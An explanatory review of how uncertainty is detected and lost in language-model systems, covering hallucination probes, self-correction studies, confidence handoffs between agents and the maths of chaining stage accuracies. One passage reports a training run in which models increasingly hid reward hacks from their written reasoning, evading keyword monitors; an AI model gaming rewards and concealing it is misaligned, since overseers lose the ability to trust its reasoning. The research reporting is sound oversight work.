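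Long texts need finer labels, because a single paragraph can contain nine real names and an invented one. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, gave Claude 4 Sonnet a web search tool and had it mark every name, date, place and citation in a text as supported or not. They counted unclear cases as invented. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In another test, the labeller found 729 of 904 planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items. These labelling errors affect both the probe's training and its evaluation scores.

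The labels cover whole phrases, though the error may be in only one token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore changed the objective during training. At first it required the probe to match the label on every token. Later it required only one high score in a wrong phrase, and low scores throughout a correct one.

Running the probe takes almost no time because the model has already computed the hidden state, and the formula needs only one multiplication per entry. This calculation takes under half a millisecond in *Grounding Probes*. Nearly all of the time in that study goes to a second model reading the finished response. A probe on the model that writes the response doesn't require this second reading.

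### How well probes work, and on what

Obeso and colleagues used AUROC to compare their probes with entropy-based signals on several kinds of text generated by Llama-3.3-70B. The probes' training data included long factual texts and trivia but no medical or mathematical sets.

| Signal | Long factual texts | Medical texts | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
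| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Adapters are small trainable additions to the model's weights. They improve detection but also change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues added a penalty that kept the output close to the original model's.

The linear probe's lead over simpler signals is large for long texts but less certain for short ones. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, plain token entropy reached 0.94 on trivia, slightly above the probe's 0.92. For an extractor that returns single figures, token entropy is worth trying before collecting labels.

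A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 can also miss many errors and raise many false alarms. The best probe caught about 72% of the invented items in long factual texts when the threshold was set to flag 10% of the correct ones. Suppose a report contains 100 names and figures, ten of them wrong. The probe would flag about seven of the wrong ones and nine of the right ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms. In another experiment, Obeso and colleagues stopped the model as soon as any token scored above a threshold and had it decline to answer. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing false answers meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct ones. They consider this impractical.

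In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.952 using plain logistic regression on three models of about 7 billion parameters. Twelve more elaborate designs did no better. They found that the hidden states of hallucinated answers differ from those of other answers mostly by a shift of their average in one direction, and that detection fell to chance once they removed that direction. This would explain why a weighted sum is enough. They used matched pairs of examples and limit their claims to that setting. Matching removes much of the variation that a probe meets in practice, so the 0.952 can't be compared with the 0.87 for long texts to measure progress.

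*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite, that nonlinear probes clearly beat linear ones when they score individual tokens. Both results could hold, since scoring a whole answer and scoring each token are different tasks. *Grounding Probes* gives a further reason to prefer linear probes, at least for research. A linear probe can only pick up what the hidden state already represents in a simple form, whereas a larger network may compute the answer itself, which makes it impossible to tell what the language model represented.

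### Transfer to new subjects

A probe trained only on trivia may fail on company accounts. Kossen and colleagues tested this by holding out whole tasks. On familiar tasks, probes trained on semantic entropy and probes trained on correctness did about equally well. On unfamiliar tasks, the semantic entropy probes scored 2 to 11 AUROC points higher (on a scale of 100), depending on the model, but still did worse than sampling ten answers. The researchers favour the explanation that uncertainty is a property of the model, so its activations should reflect it on any subject, while correctness depends on facts outside the model.

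Kossen and colleagues also suggest that a correctness probe may learn to recognise which subjects the model is bad at. Their semantic entropy probes may have a similar problem. On a set of biomedical questions, the probes predicted semantic entropy very well even from early layers of one model. Many of those were yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for different answers, so a probe could score highly just by recognising the question type. The probe did better in another test, where supplying a passage containing the answer raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had never seen such passages in training.

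More recent evidence on transfer is mixed. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained a classifier for each of six fields on small sets of neurons apparently linked to hallucination, then tested each classifier on all six. In all five models, the classifiers did worse outside their own field, which suggests that the neurons involved differ between fields. Yet the probes in the table above did as well on medical texts as on the texts they were trained on. The most likely reason is that Obeso and colleagues trained them on a broad mixture of topics, biographies, citations and court cases, and used whole hidden states. The probes' AUROC on long texts was also about 0.10 lower when they were trained only on short answers. A team that wants a probe for financial filings should probably include long financial texts in the training data and test the probe on others it has never seen.

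It is even less certain whether a probe trained on factual questions can recognise a wrong action in a long series of tool calls. None of the papers that Lin and colleagues surveyed had tested this.

Probes also transfer between models. When a probe on one model was applied to text that another model had written, its AUROC was typically only 0.02–0.04 lower than on its own model's text. So the probe can't be relying mainly on an internal uncertainty signal that exists only while the text is being written. It seems to rely more on signals that arise when a model processes finished text and a name or date doesn't match what it learned in training. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a smaller model lacks the knowledge to judge it.

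### Can a model report on its own state?

A probe is a separate program that reads a model's activations, whereas introspection would mean that the model can report on them itself. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He identified the activation pattern for a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The best-performing model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable settings.

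The experiment provides some evidence that a model's report can depend on its internal state, because nothing in the conversation revealed the planted concept. But a method that misses four out of five cases is a poor way to detect errors, and recognizing a planted concept is different from recognizing doubt about a figure in a filing.

A model's internal knowledge can also affect its behaviour without the model reporting it. Obeso and colleagues cite earlier work that found directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it recognises a name. Changing the activations along those directions changed whether the model answered a question or declined. A model may therefore decline for a good reason and still be unable to explain that reason accurately.

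### From noticing an error to correcting it

If a model could recognise its weak answers, asking it to review them should help. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to find problems in their own answers and improve them, with no outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which a system in use can't do.

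Models seem to have more trouble finding their errors than repairing them. Lin and colleagues cite research in which models repaired errors much more readily when someone told them where to look. They also cite a case in which a model may keep defending a false claim from earlier in its answer, even though it identifies the same claim as false when shown it alone.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared how often models corrected the same error when it was in the user's message and when it was in their own unfinished answer. Across 14 models, the average "blind spot" was 64.5%, meaning roughly that models missed almost two thirds of the errors in their own text that they could correct in a user's. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models evidently had the ability to correct their own errors but mostly failed to start using it.

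Tsui traces this to training data, because the example answers people write for models rarely include a mistake followed by a correction. Reasoning models instead practise on problems with checkable answers, and training rewards whatever leads to the right result, including going back over a faulty step. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that, with thinking turned on, Qwen3 no longer made extra errors after a history full of errors. Huang and colleagues' result therefore needs a new test before it is applied to today's reasoning models.

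A model that gets better at correcting its errors doesn't necessarily get better at estimating its confidence. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that longer reasoning can make confidence in the final answer less well calibrated.

### When all the signals are quiet

Disagreement between samples only exposes errors that vary from one sample to the next. If a model learned a common misconception in training, it will give the same wrong answer ten times, and the semantic entropy will be zero. The same happens if the extractor reads the wrong row of a table every time. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to arbitrary errors for this reason. They infer from their results that such errors made up a large part of what models got wrong, but they tested models from 2023, and the mix may have changed.

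Semantic entropy misses misconceptions that a model states confidently, and a probe trained on it has the same weakness because its training labels mark those errors as safe. Labels from web searches could in principle teach a probe to catch some of them, if the search doesn't return the same misconception. Even then, Obeso and colleagues' method looks for invented names and dates, so it could miss a false claim that two real companies merged.

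Length is a problem here too. Xia and colleagues note that signals often apply to single tokens while decisions concern whole responses, so a system has to combine many scores into one. If it uses the highest score, as in the experiment where the model declined to answer, every extra name adds another chance of a false alarm. If each name had a 10% chance of a false alarm and the alarms were independent, a correct answer with 20 names would have an 88% chance of triggering at least one. The alarms probably aren't independent, but long answers will still look worse than short ones of the same quality.

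Readers can check a model's written reasoning for admissions of guesswork or shortcuts, but the reasoning can leave these out, and training can make such omissions more common. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* described a small training run, separate from any production model, which Google analysed to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts in this case were reward hacks, ways of getting a good score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026) quotes the report's description of the run in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

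During training, words associated with such hacks became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored the run by searching the reasoning for those words would have thought the behaviour was improving when it was getting worse. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, hacks were still mentioned about as often as before, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

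## How does doubt get lost when one component hands work to the next?

A component's doubt can help the rest of the system only if it reaches the component that has to act on it, and most handoffs don't pass it on. A search engine needs a query, a calculator needs a number and a database needs a complete command, so the sending component has to choose one option before it sends anything.

### How a near-tie comes to look like a firm choice

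Suppose the extractor in the accounts example finds three rows that might be the cost of goods sold. It gives $71.2 billion a probability of 0.36, $63.1 billion 0.34 and $60.5 billion 0.30. With a clearer filing, it might have given $71.2 billion a probability of 0.95 and the others 0.03 and 0.02. Either way, it sends the analyst only "$71.2 billion". If the extractor's probabilities are well calibrated, that figure has a 64% chance of being wrong in the first case and a 5% chance in the second, but the analyst's input is the same in both.

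Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, use the same probabilities for an agent choosing a search query. They treat the interface between two components as a function that turns a distribution over possible outputs into one output. Many different distributions produce the same output, so nobody can recover the distribution from the output. The near-tie has an entropy of 1.58 bits, almost the maximum for three options, and the firm choice has 0.33 bits. Once the extractor outputs a single figure, the entropy is zero in both cases.

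Shi and colleagues call the result confidence laundering, because the form of the output makes it look more reliable than the decision behind it. A completed data field looks as if someone has checked it, and a well-formed command looks ready to run. In one of their examples, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. If the agent that reads the search results reports only that Zimmer wrote the music and was born in Germany, its report gives the next agent no sign that the user might have meant Howard.

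### What the relaying agent's uncertainty measures

*Lost in Communication*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested whether an agent that receives a doubtful answer becomes uncertain itself. If so, a system could measure only the last agent's uncertainty. In the test, a subagent answered a question and an orchestrator relayed the reply. The researchers applied four standard uncertainty estimators to both agents, using three open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). The tasks involved recalling facts, estimating magnitudes and using tools.

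The two agents' uncertainty correlated only weakly, even when the researchers held the relayed content fixed. They call this failure "vanishing uncertainty", meaning that the signal weakens between the agent that produces it and the agent that uses it.

This is probably because these estimators measure a model's confidence in its own output. Once "$71.2 billion" is in an orchestrator's input, copying the figure is easy, so the orchestrator can assign a very high probability to what it writes next. Its low uncertainty score fairly estimates its local uncertainty but leaves out the uncertainty from the extractor.

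A weak correlation doesn't prove that the doubt shrank. The orchestrator could be just as uncertain on average, but about different answers. Noise in the estimators would also lower the correlation, even if some of the doubt reached the orchestrator. In either case, a system that monitors only its last agent is likely to miss errors that started earlier.

### Numbers and written caveats

The alternative is to send the doubt along with the result. The extractor could do this in at least five ways.

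| Carrier | What the analyst receives with "$71.2 billion" | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.36 | What else the figure could be |
| Written caveat | "Another row may be the right one" | How likely that is |
| List of alternatives | $63.1 billion, $60.5 billion | Which figure is most likely |
| Probability distribution | All three figures with their probabilities | Why the extractor hesitated |
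| Internal activations | Thousands of numbers from inside the extractor's model | A form that people can read |

Doubt is easiest to pass on as a numerical confidence score, but the score has to be accurate. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports that a model's confidence in its own answers had a Brier score above 0.34 on logic and mathematics before training. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave 50% confidence would score 0.25.

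The researchers then trained the agents to produce and use confidence scores, and tested the effect of tampering with the scores. Random values misled the downstream agent. When the researchers marked the score as unavailable, the agent judged the content for itself and kept its accuracy, although its own confidence became less reliable. A system without a trustworthy estimate should therefore probably mark it as missing rather than fill in a default such as 0.9.

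Written caveats can explain what is uncertain, but they tend to disappear when a model rewrites the text. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences and had another model judge whether the result sounded more or less certain. One radiology report described a lung disease as one possible explanation for what the scan showed, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase stated that the disease was the cause.

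In one study, language models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings they paraphrased, depending on the model. When they rewrote the findings as news, the share reached 75%. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. The effect grew when medical text was paraphrased repeatedly. The Claude 4.5 model in the study had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Different prompts reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it.

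The rates are rough because people agreed only weakly about which of two texts sounded more certain. But the judge matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did, and random disagreement wouldn't explain why the changes lean towards greater certainty.

Summaries of longer texts have a similar problem. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models often left out details that limited a finding's scope, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, their summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing an overly broad claim as summaries written by people. Those models are now old, but Belem and colleagues' results with newer ones suggest the tendency has persisted.

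*Facts Without Rules* (2026) describes the same kind of loss with privacy restrictions. When an agent summarised its work for the next one, it kept the facts but often dropped the phrases that restricted their use. The next agent then treated a confidential fact as an ordinary one. If caveats about reliability are lost in the same way, storing them in a separate field that no model rewrites would be safer.

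### Alternatives and probabilities

With a list of alternatives, the analyst can repeat the calculation for each candidate, which a confidence score doesn't allow. If the previous year's cost was about $65.7 billion, then $71.2 billion means a rise of about 8%, $63.1 billion a fall of 4% and $60.5 billion a fall of 8%. Two of the three candidates imply a fall, so the writer can't responsibly explain a rise.

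If the extractor also sends the probabilities, the analyst can see that a fall is more likely than a rise, by 0.64 to 0.36. The extractor sent only the most likely figure, which leads to the less likely conclusion, a rise. Adding just that figure's probability, 0.36, would give the analyst reason to be careful but wouldn't show that the direction of the change was in doubt.

There is less experimental evidence for sending distributions than this argument might suggest. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) tested a three-stage system on multiple-choice questions, showing the question only to the first stage. When the stages relayed a probability for each of the four options, 75.2% of the final answers were correct, compared with 58.1% when they relayed prose.

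The comparison used only 50 questions, and the first agent's instructions differed between the two versions. In the prose version, it had to analyse the question without answering it, while in the other, it had to assign probabilities to the answers. The last stage then picked the option with the highest probability, so passing on only that option's letter would have given the same result. The experiment shows how much a handoff can lose, but it doesn't isolate the value of passing on doubt.

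### Internal activations

Shi and colleagues argue that numbers and words lose too much information about a model's doubt, and that components should also pass on part of the model's internal state. They tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. For each question, the model Qwen-1.5B wrote a web search query, read the results and answered. The researchers sampled 20 answers per question and labeled the model's uncertainty as high or low using semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning.

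They then tested how well a downstream predictor could recover these labels from different messages, using AUROC to measure how well it separated high uncertainty from low.

| Message | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and written description of doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and activations | 0.874 | 89.3% |

More uncertainty could be recovered from the activations than from the written description or the score, but the accuracies look less impressive next to a simple baseline. In a related analysis of 600 questions, a strict threshold put about 79% in the high-uncertainty group. If the same threshold applied here, a predictor that always output "uncertain" would be about as accurate as the written description and more accurate than the score.

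The test also can't show that a single number is not enough to convey this kind of doubt. The labels come mainly from semantic entropy, which is itself a single number, so sending that number would have allowed almost perfect recovery. The score used in the experiment was evidently a poor substitute for semantic entropy. The better argument for richer messages is still that a single score doesn't show which remedy is needed.

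The test is reasonable evidence that one small model's activations contain information about its uncertainty that its answers omit. But even the best result concerns whether the model's answers vary, which is different from whether they are wrong. The downstream component only had to predict a label, so the test doesn't show that a working agent would make better decisions with the activations. It also doesn't show which way of passing on uncertainty would work best in a system of large models.

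Activations are also awkward to send because the sender has to expose its internal state, which many commercial models don't do, and the receiver needs a way to interpret it. Shi and colleagues suggest converting the activations into a few vectors that the receiving model reads alongside its ordinary input, or passing some activations directly. A probe could also turn them into a score, but that brings back the limits of a single number. Xia and colleagues argue more generally that the more detail a signal contains, the harder it is to pass through an interface that another component can use.

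### When a score survives but its meaning changes

A component can misinterpret a number even when every handoff has passed it on unchanged, so the record that Xia and colleagues propose keeps a signal together with its context. The record for the doubtful cost figure might look like this at two points in a run.

| Part of the record | At the analyst | In the finished report |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0.36 | "Cost figure unconfirmed" |
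| What it is about | Whether $71.2 billion comes from the right row | Whether there is enough support to act on the growth rate |
| What it is for | Deciding whether to recheck | Warning the reader |
| Where it is held | The system's stored data | The text of the report |
| Whose doubt it is | The extractor's model | The whole system |
| Who uses it | The analyst | The reader |

Almost everything changes between the two columns, which is fine as long as the system records the changes. Xia and colleagues identify three ways a change can go wrong unnoticed. In semantic drift, converting a signal changes what it means. For example, "seven of ten sampled answers agreed" may become "70% likely to be true", although agreement is not the same as truth. In object drift, a later component mistakes doubt about one thing for doubt about another. In role mismatch, a component uses a signal for a decision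 that the signal can't support.

Retrieval coverage, a measure of how much of a question the retrieved passages address, can go wrong in the last two ways. Suppose the retriever fetches last year's filing by mistake. The filing has all the right headings, so coverage might be 0.95. A low score would have been a good reason to search again, but a system that proceeds just because the score is high gives the measure a role it can't support. If the analyst then finds "0.95" beside the cost figure and reads it as the chance that the figure is true, object drift has also occurred. Recalibrating the score wouldn't help, because it was correct throughout as a measure of coverage.

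Role mismatch can also affect a score that ranks every error below every correct output. The overconfident extractor in the first section gave even its wrong figures a score of 0.85, so a gate that accepts everything above 0.8 would let all the errors through.

### Can the receiver work out the doubt again?

Shi and colleagues argue that the analyst cannot tell from "$71.2 billion" alone whether the figure was a firm choice or a near-tie. The message is the same in both cases, so any estimate of reliability based only on the message must be the same too.

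This is a case of the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. If the message depends on the truth only through the extractor's evidence, then:

information in the analyst's estimate ≤ information in the message ≤ information in the extractor's evidence

"Information" here means mutual information with the truth. The inequality holds however the analyst processes the message, as long as the message is its only evidence about the truth.

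Ao and colleagues prove a corresponding result for decisions in networks of agents. Without new outside information, no arrangement of agents can do better on average than one ideal decision maker who sees all the evidence. They also derive the loss from a handoff, which for the Brier score is the average squared gap between the belief that the full evidence supports and the belief that the message supports.

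Suppose near-ties and firm choices are equally common. An analyst that receives only the figure should give it a probability of (0.36 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.655 every time. This differs from the extractor's probability by 0.295 in both cases, so losing that probability in the handoff adds 0.295² = 0.087 to the Brier score, raising it from 0.139 to 0.226.

These results limit what an ideal reader could learn from a message. Real models are far from ideal, so a stronger model may notice something that a weaker one overlooked, and thinking longer about the same evidence can help for the same reason. Messages also contain some signs of doubt, as in the HotpotQA test, where predictions from the answer alone were slightly better than guessing.

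The limit no longer applies once the receiver gets new evidence. An analyst that opens the filing can compare the three rows itself and may find a footnote that the extractor missed. When Ao and colleagues asked a model questions about 200 fictional entities, accuracy was 24.3% without a lookup tool, about what guessing among four options would give, and 82.7% with one. On ordinary exam questions, where the model already knew most of the answers, access to Wikipedia didn't help. Accuracy was 87.2% with it and 90.7% without it.

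Going back to the sources only partly makes up for doubt that wasn't passed on. Unless the extractor flags doubtful figures, the analyst has to repeat earlier work by rechecking every figure, or guess which ones need it. Access to the filing also doesn't guarantee a proper check, because receivers sometimes adopt a sender's wrong answer even when they have the evidence to correct it.

A handoff can be easier to check if it includes the relevant evidence. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) tested messages in which subagents reported their progress and uncertainty, proposed a change of plan and attached the tool results behind the proposal. Removing any of these parts lowered success on GAIA2, a benchmark for AI agents, and removing the tool results lowered it most. The extractor could similarly send the three candidate rows and their page numbers along with its probabilities.

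## Why can the confidence of each stage not simply be multiplied?

Even if each stage passed on an accurate confidence score, the system would have to combine the scores into one estimate for the whole run. The obvious way is to multiply them. If 20 stages are each right 98% of the time, the product is 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, which implies that about a third of runs would go wrong.

An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly uses this calculation to warn about long chains of agents. At 98% each, five agents give 90.4% and ten give 81.7%. Engineers know the rule as Lusser's law, and it needs three assumptions:

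- The stages err independently, so an error at one says nothing about the others.
- Any error ruins the final result.
- Each stage is as accurate inside the run as its separate figure suggests.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) explicitly states the first two assumptions before deriving the rule. Under all three assumptions, the chance of success falls to one half after about ln 0.5 / ln *p* stages, where *p* is the accuracy of each stage. This is about 34 stages at 98% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue that small gains in accuracy matter a great deal.

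### Two stages and one coin

Lin and colleagues prove that the product of the stages' confidences can be wrong even when each stage is perfectly calibrated. Suppose two stages each succeed half the time and always report a confidence of 0.5. Both are calibrated, and the product is 0.25. But one toss of a fair coin could decide both outcomes. The run would then succeed half the time if both stages succeed on heads, but never if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, even though the reported confidences are the same in both cases.

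For two stages with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the exact formula is:

chance that both are right = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. It is 1 in the first coin example, −1 in the second and 0 for independent stages. Suppose the retriever in the accounts example finds the right filing 90% of the time, the extractor's figure is right 90% of the time, and the correlation is 0.5. The chance that both are right is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855.

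| Outcome | Independent | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85.5% |
| Exactly one wrong | 18% | 9% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.5% |

Both columns contain 20 errors per 100 runs. With correlation, the errors fall in fewer runs, so more runs have none. This helps a chain, where every stage has to be right, but hurts a system that relies on backups. If the two components were extractors reading the same table, and one correct reading was enough, the system would fail in 5.5% of runs instead of 1%.

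Stage accuracies alone only set limits on how often every stage is right, because that also depends on how the stages' errors are correlated. With twenty stages at 98%, the lowest possible figure is 60%, which applies if no two errors ever occur in the same run, so that 20 × 2% = 40% of runs contain one. The highest is 98%, which applies if all the stages fail together. The upper limit is always the accuracy of the weakest stage. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) includes the option of rating a run by its lowest step confidence, which is therefore the most optimistic figure the scores allow.

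Some papers get the direction of the effect wrong. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that positively correlated errors make flawless long runs exponentially rarer than independent errors would. They correctly show that correlation makes the number of errors vary more from run to run, but correlation also usually makes flawless runs more common. If the 20 stages always failed together, 98% of runs would be flawless, yet their formula puts the figure at no more than 2%. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) also suggests that a cascade from one wrong assumption can push the chance of a fully correct output below the product.

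Early mistakes cause later ones, which makes the later stages less accurate on average but doesn't reduce the number of flawless runs, because the extra errors fall in runs that already contained one. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work out value-added tax, correctly states that overall accuracy is higher than the product of the stages' accuracies if errors cluster on the same hard cases, and lower if errors are spread across different cases or if handoffs add more.

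### A product that is always exact

Multiplication does work if each factor takes account of what came before:

chance of a flawless run = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Here *q*ₖ is the chance that stage *k* is right given that all earlier stages were right. The formula is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however the errors depend on each other. In the correlated example, the extractor errs in 5% of runs with the right filing and 55% of runs with the wrong one, or 10% of runs overall. The correct probability that both stages are right is therefore 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

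Whether a team can multiply its stages' accuracies therefore depends on how it measured them. Testing a stage on correct inputs measures roughly *q*, which reflects only local uncertainty, and multiplying these figures should give about the right probability of a flawless run. Accuracy measured on complete runs also reflects inherited errors, so multiplying those figures counts the retriever's mistakes twice, once in its own accuracy and again in the extractor's.

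Even a test on correct inputs is only approximate, because *q* can change during a run. If hard cases fail early, the runs that are still error-free are mostly easy ones, and *q* rises. *q* can also fall, for example if accuracy declines as the context gets longer.

Results on whole tasks suggest that the first effect can be strong. Toby Ord had proposed that AI agents have a constant failure rate, like the decay rate of a radioactive atom. Ord (2026), in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew this after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to data on how agents' success depends on task length. Length here means how long the task takes a person. The curve is:

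chance of success = 2^(−(*L*/*H*)^*k*)

*L* is the length of the task, and *H* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A constant failure rate corresponds to *k* = 1, but *k* was about 0.6 for the AI models. With *k* at 0.6, the agent would succeed 20% of the time on a task four times as long as *H*, compared with 6% under a constant rate, and 84% of the time on a task a tenth as long as *H*, compared with 93%. Ord warns that another curve fits slightly better and gives very different predictions for very short tasks.

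The data in *Beyond pass@1* show a similar pattern. Ten models succeeded on 76.3% of tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 52.1% of those that take two hours or more. If each five minutes of work failed independently at the same rate as a short task, fewer than 1% of the long tasks would succeed. Neither result measures *q* directly, because the time a person needs is a poor measure of the number of stages, and agents can correct errors as they work.

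### How far off can the product be?

Lin and colleagues also derive a limit on the error from multiplying ordinary accuracies. Let *p*ₖ be the accuracy of stage *k* over all runs and *R* the true chance of a flawless run. Then:

|*R* − *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ| ≤ |*q*₂ − *p*₂| + |*q*₃ − *p*₃| + … + |*q*ₙ − *p*ₙ|

This holds because we can replace the *p*s in the product with the *q*s one at a time. The other factors are at most 1, so each replacement changes the product by at most the gap between *q* and *p* at that stage. The first stage adds nothing because no stage comes before it. In the two-stage example, the limit is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 and the actual error is 0.045.

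The size of each gap is:

*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ = ρₖ √(*p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)) √((1 − *R*ₖ₋₁)/*R*ₖ₋₁)

*R*ₖ₋₁ is the chance that all the stages before *k* are right, and ρₖ is the correlation between stage *k* being right and all the earlier ones being right. Correlations between pairs of stages are not enough, because they don't determine how often three or more stages all succeed together.

The limit weakens over long runs because the last square root grows as flawless runs become rarer, so the same correlation produces a larger gap. With stages that are about 90% accurate, the number that multiplies ρ rises from 0.10 at the second stage to 0.76 at the twentieth. These multipliers add up to about 8, so a correlation of 0.13 at every stage brings the limit above 1. The limit is then uninformative, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. With stages that are 98% accurate, the multipliers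 add up to only about 1.2, and a correlation of 0.1 would keep the error within about 12 percentage points.

Estimating these correlations also requires many runs in which someone has labelled every stage's output as right or wrong. If each stage were 90% accurate, only about 135 of 1,000 runs would reach the twentieth stage without an error, and only those runs could be used to estimate *q*₂₀.

### When the product is too high

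When one error triggers another, each stage is more accurate if the earlier stages made no errors, so multiplying the stages' true accuracies underestimates how often the whole system succeeds. This clustering of errors therefore does not explain why a system would fail more often than its scores predict.

Suppose ten stages each report a confidence of 0.98. The product is 0.82, but only 60% of runs are flawless. If errors cluster, the true accuracies must multiply to less than 0.60, so the stages are right less than 95% of the time on average (geometric mean). Their error rate is then at least two and a half times the 2% they report, which points to a problem in the confidence scores. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, inflated confidence raised the estimate by about 0.47, and clustering offset only about 0.05 of that.

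When the scores vary from run to run, their product can be too high on average even if each stage is calibrated. This can happen if the scores rise and fall together more than the outcomes do, so it helps to check how the scores vary together as well as whether each stage is calibrated.

Scores can also be too high because they come from tests outside the run. *R-HORIZON* (2025) chained mathematics problems so that each depended on the previous answer, and counted a chain as correct only if every answer was right. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved 92.3% of single problems. Multiplying that rate over five problems gives about 67%, but the model solved only 29.2% of five-problem chains, equivalent to an average of about 78% per problem.

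Most of the additional errors were in solving the individual problems, and few came from passing an answer to the next one. Models also often stopped before answering every problem, and they spent too much of their reasoning on the first ones. But the shortfall depends heavily on the task. On the 2024 AIME, the same model solved 69.2% of the five-problem chains, close to the 72% that the product rule predicts.

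### Retries and repairs

The chance of a flawless run can be much lower than the chance of a correct result. If the retriever fetches the wrong filing, detects the error and tries again, a step has failed but the report may still be correct.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated or beyond repair. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of moving beyond repair. The product rule gives a 5% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If contaminated runs are never repaired, about 10% of runs avoid final failure over those 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance of repair at each step, about 60% do. These numbers are illustrative, but the error rate of a clean run is 3% in both cases, so it can't predict the outcome on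 its own.

The O'Reilly article includes repairs by adjusting the accuracy of each stage:

accuracy with a gate = *p* + (1 − *p*)*v*

Here *v* is the share of errors that the gate catches, and the formula assumes that the system then fixes all of them. With *p* = 0.98 and *v* = 0.9, the accuracy of each stage rises to 0.998, and the figure for 20 stages rises from 67% to 96%. But the formula also assumes that every gate catches the same share, whatever the earlier gates missed, which was far from true in Singh and Pawar's pipeline. The article recommends checking that outputs have the right fields, data types and ranges. Such a gate would let "$71.2 billion" through, because it is a valid amount of money.

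Retries may also work less well than first attempts. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on GPT-4, which is now an old model. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Part of the difference may be that failed edits are more common on hard tasks, where the next attempt is also more likely to fail.

### What should count as a stage's success?

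Another way to allow for repairs is to count a stage as successful if the task can still succeed after that stage has finished. An extractor that misreads a figure then counts as successful if the error can still be repaired, while a correct step that leads to a dead end counts as a failure. Lin and colleagues point out that, with this definition, a run succeeds exactly when every stage does.

The new definition also resolves the coin example in which the run never succeeds. The first stage now always counts as failing, because even when it does its own job, the second stage will fail. The first stage's confidence of 0.5 is therefore no longer calibrated.

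The new definition doesn't completely remove the problem with multiplying, although Lin and colleagues conclude that it does. In the other coin example, where both stages succeed on heads, each stage still succeeds half the time under the new definition, so the product is 0.25 for a run that succeeds half the time. The product is right only if each score is conditional, giving the chance that the task can still succeed after that stage if it could before.

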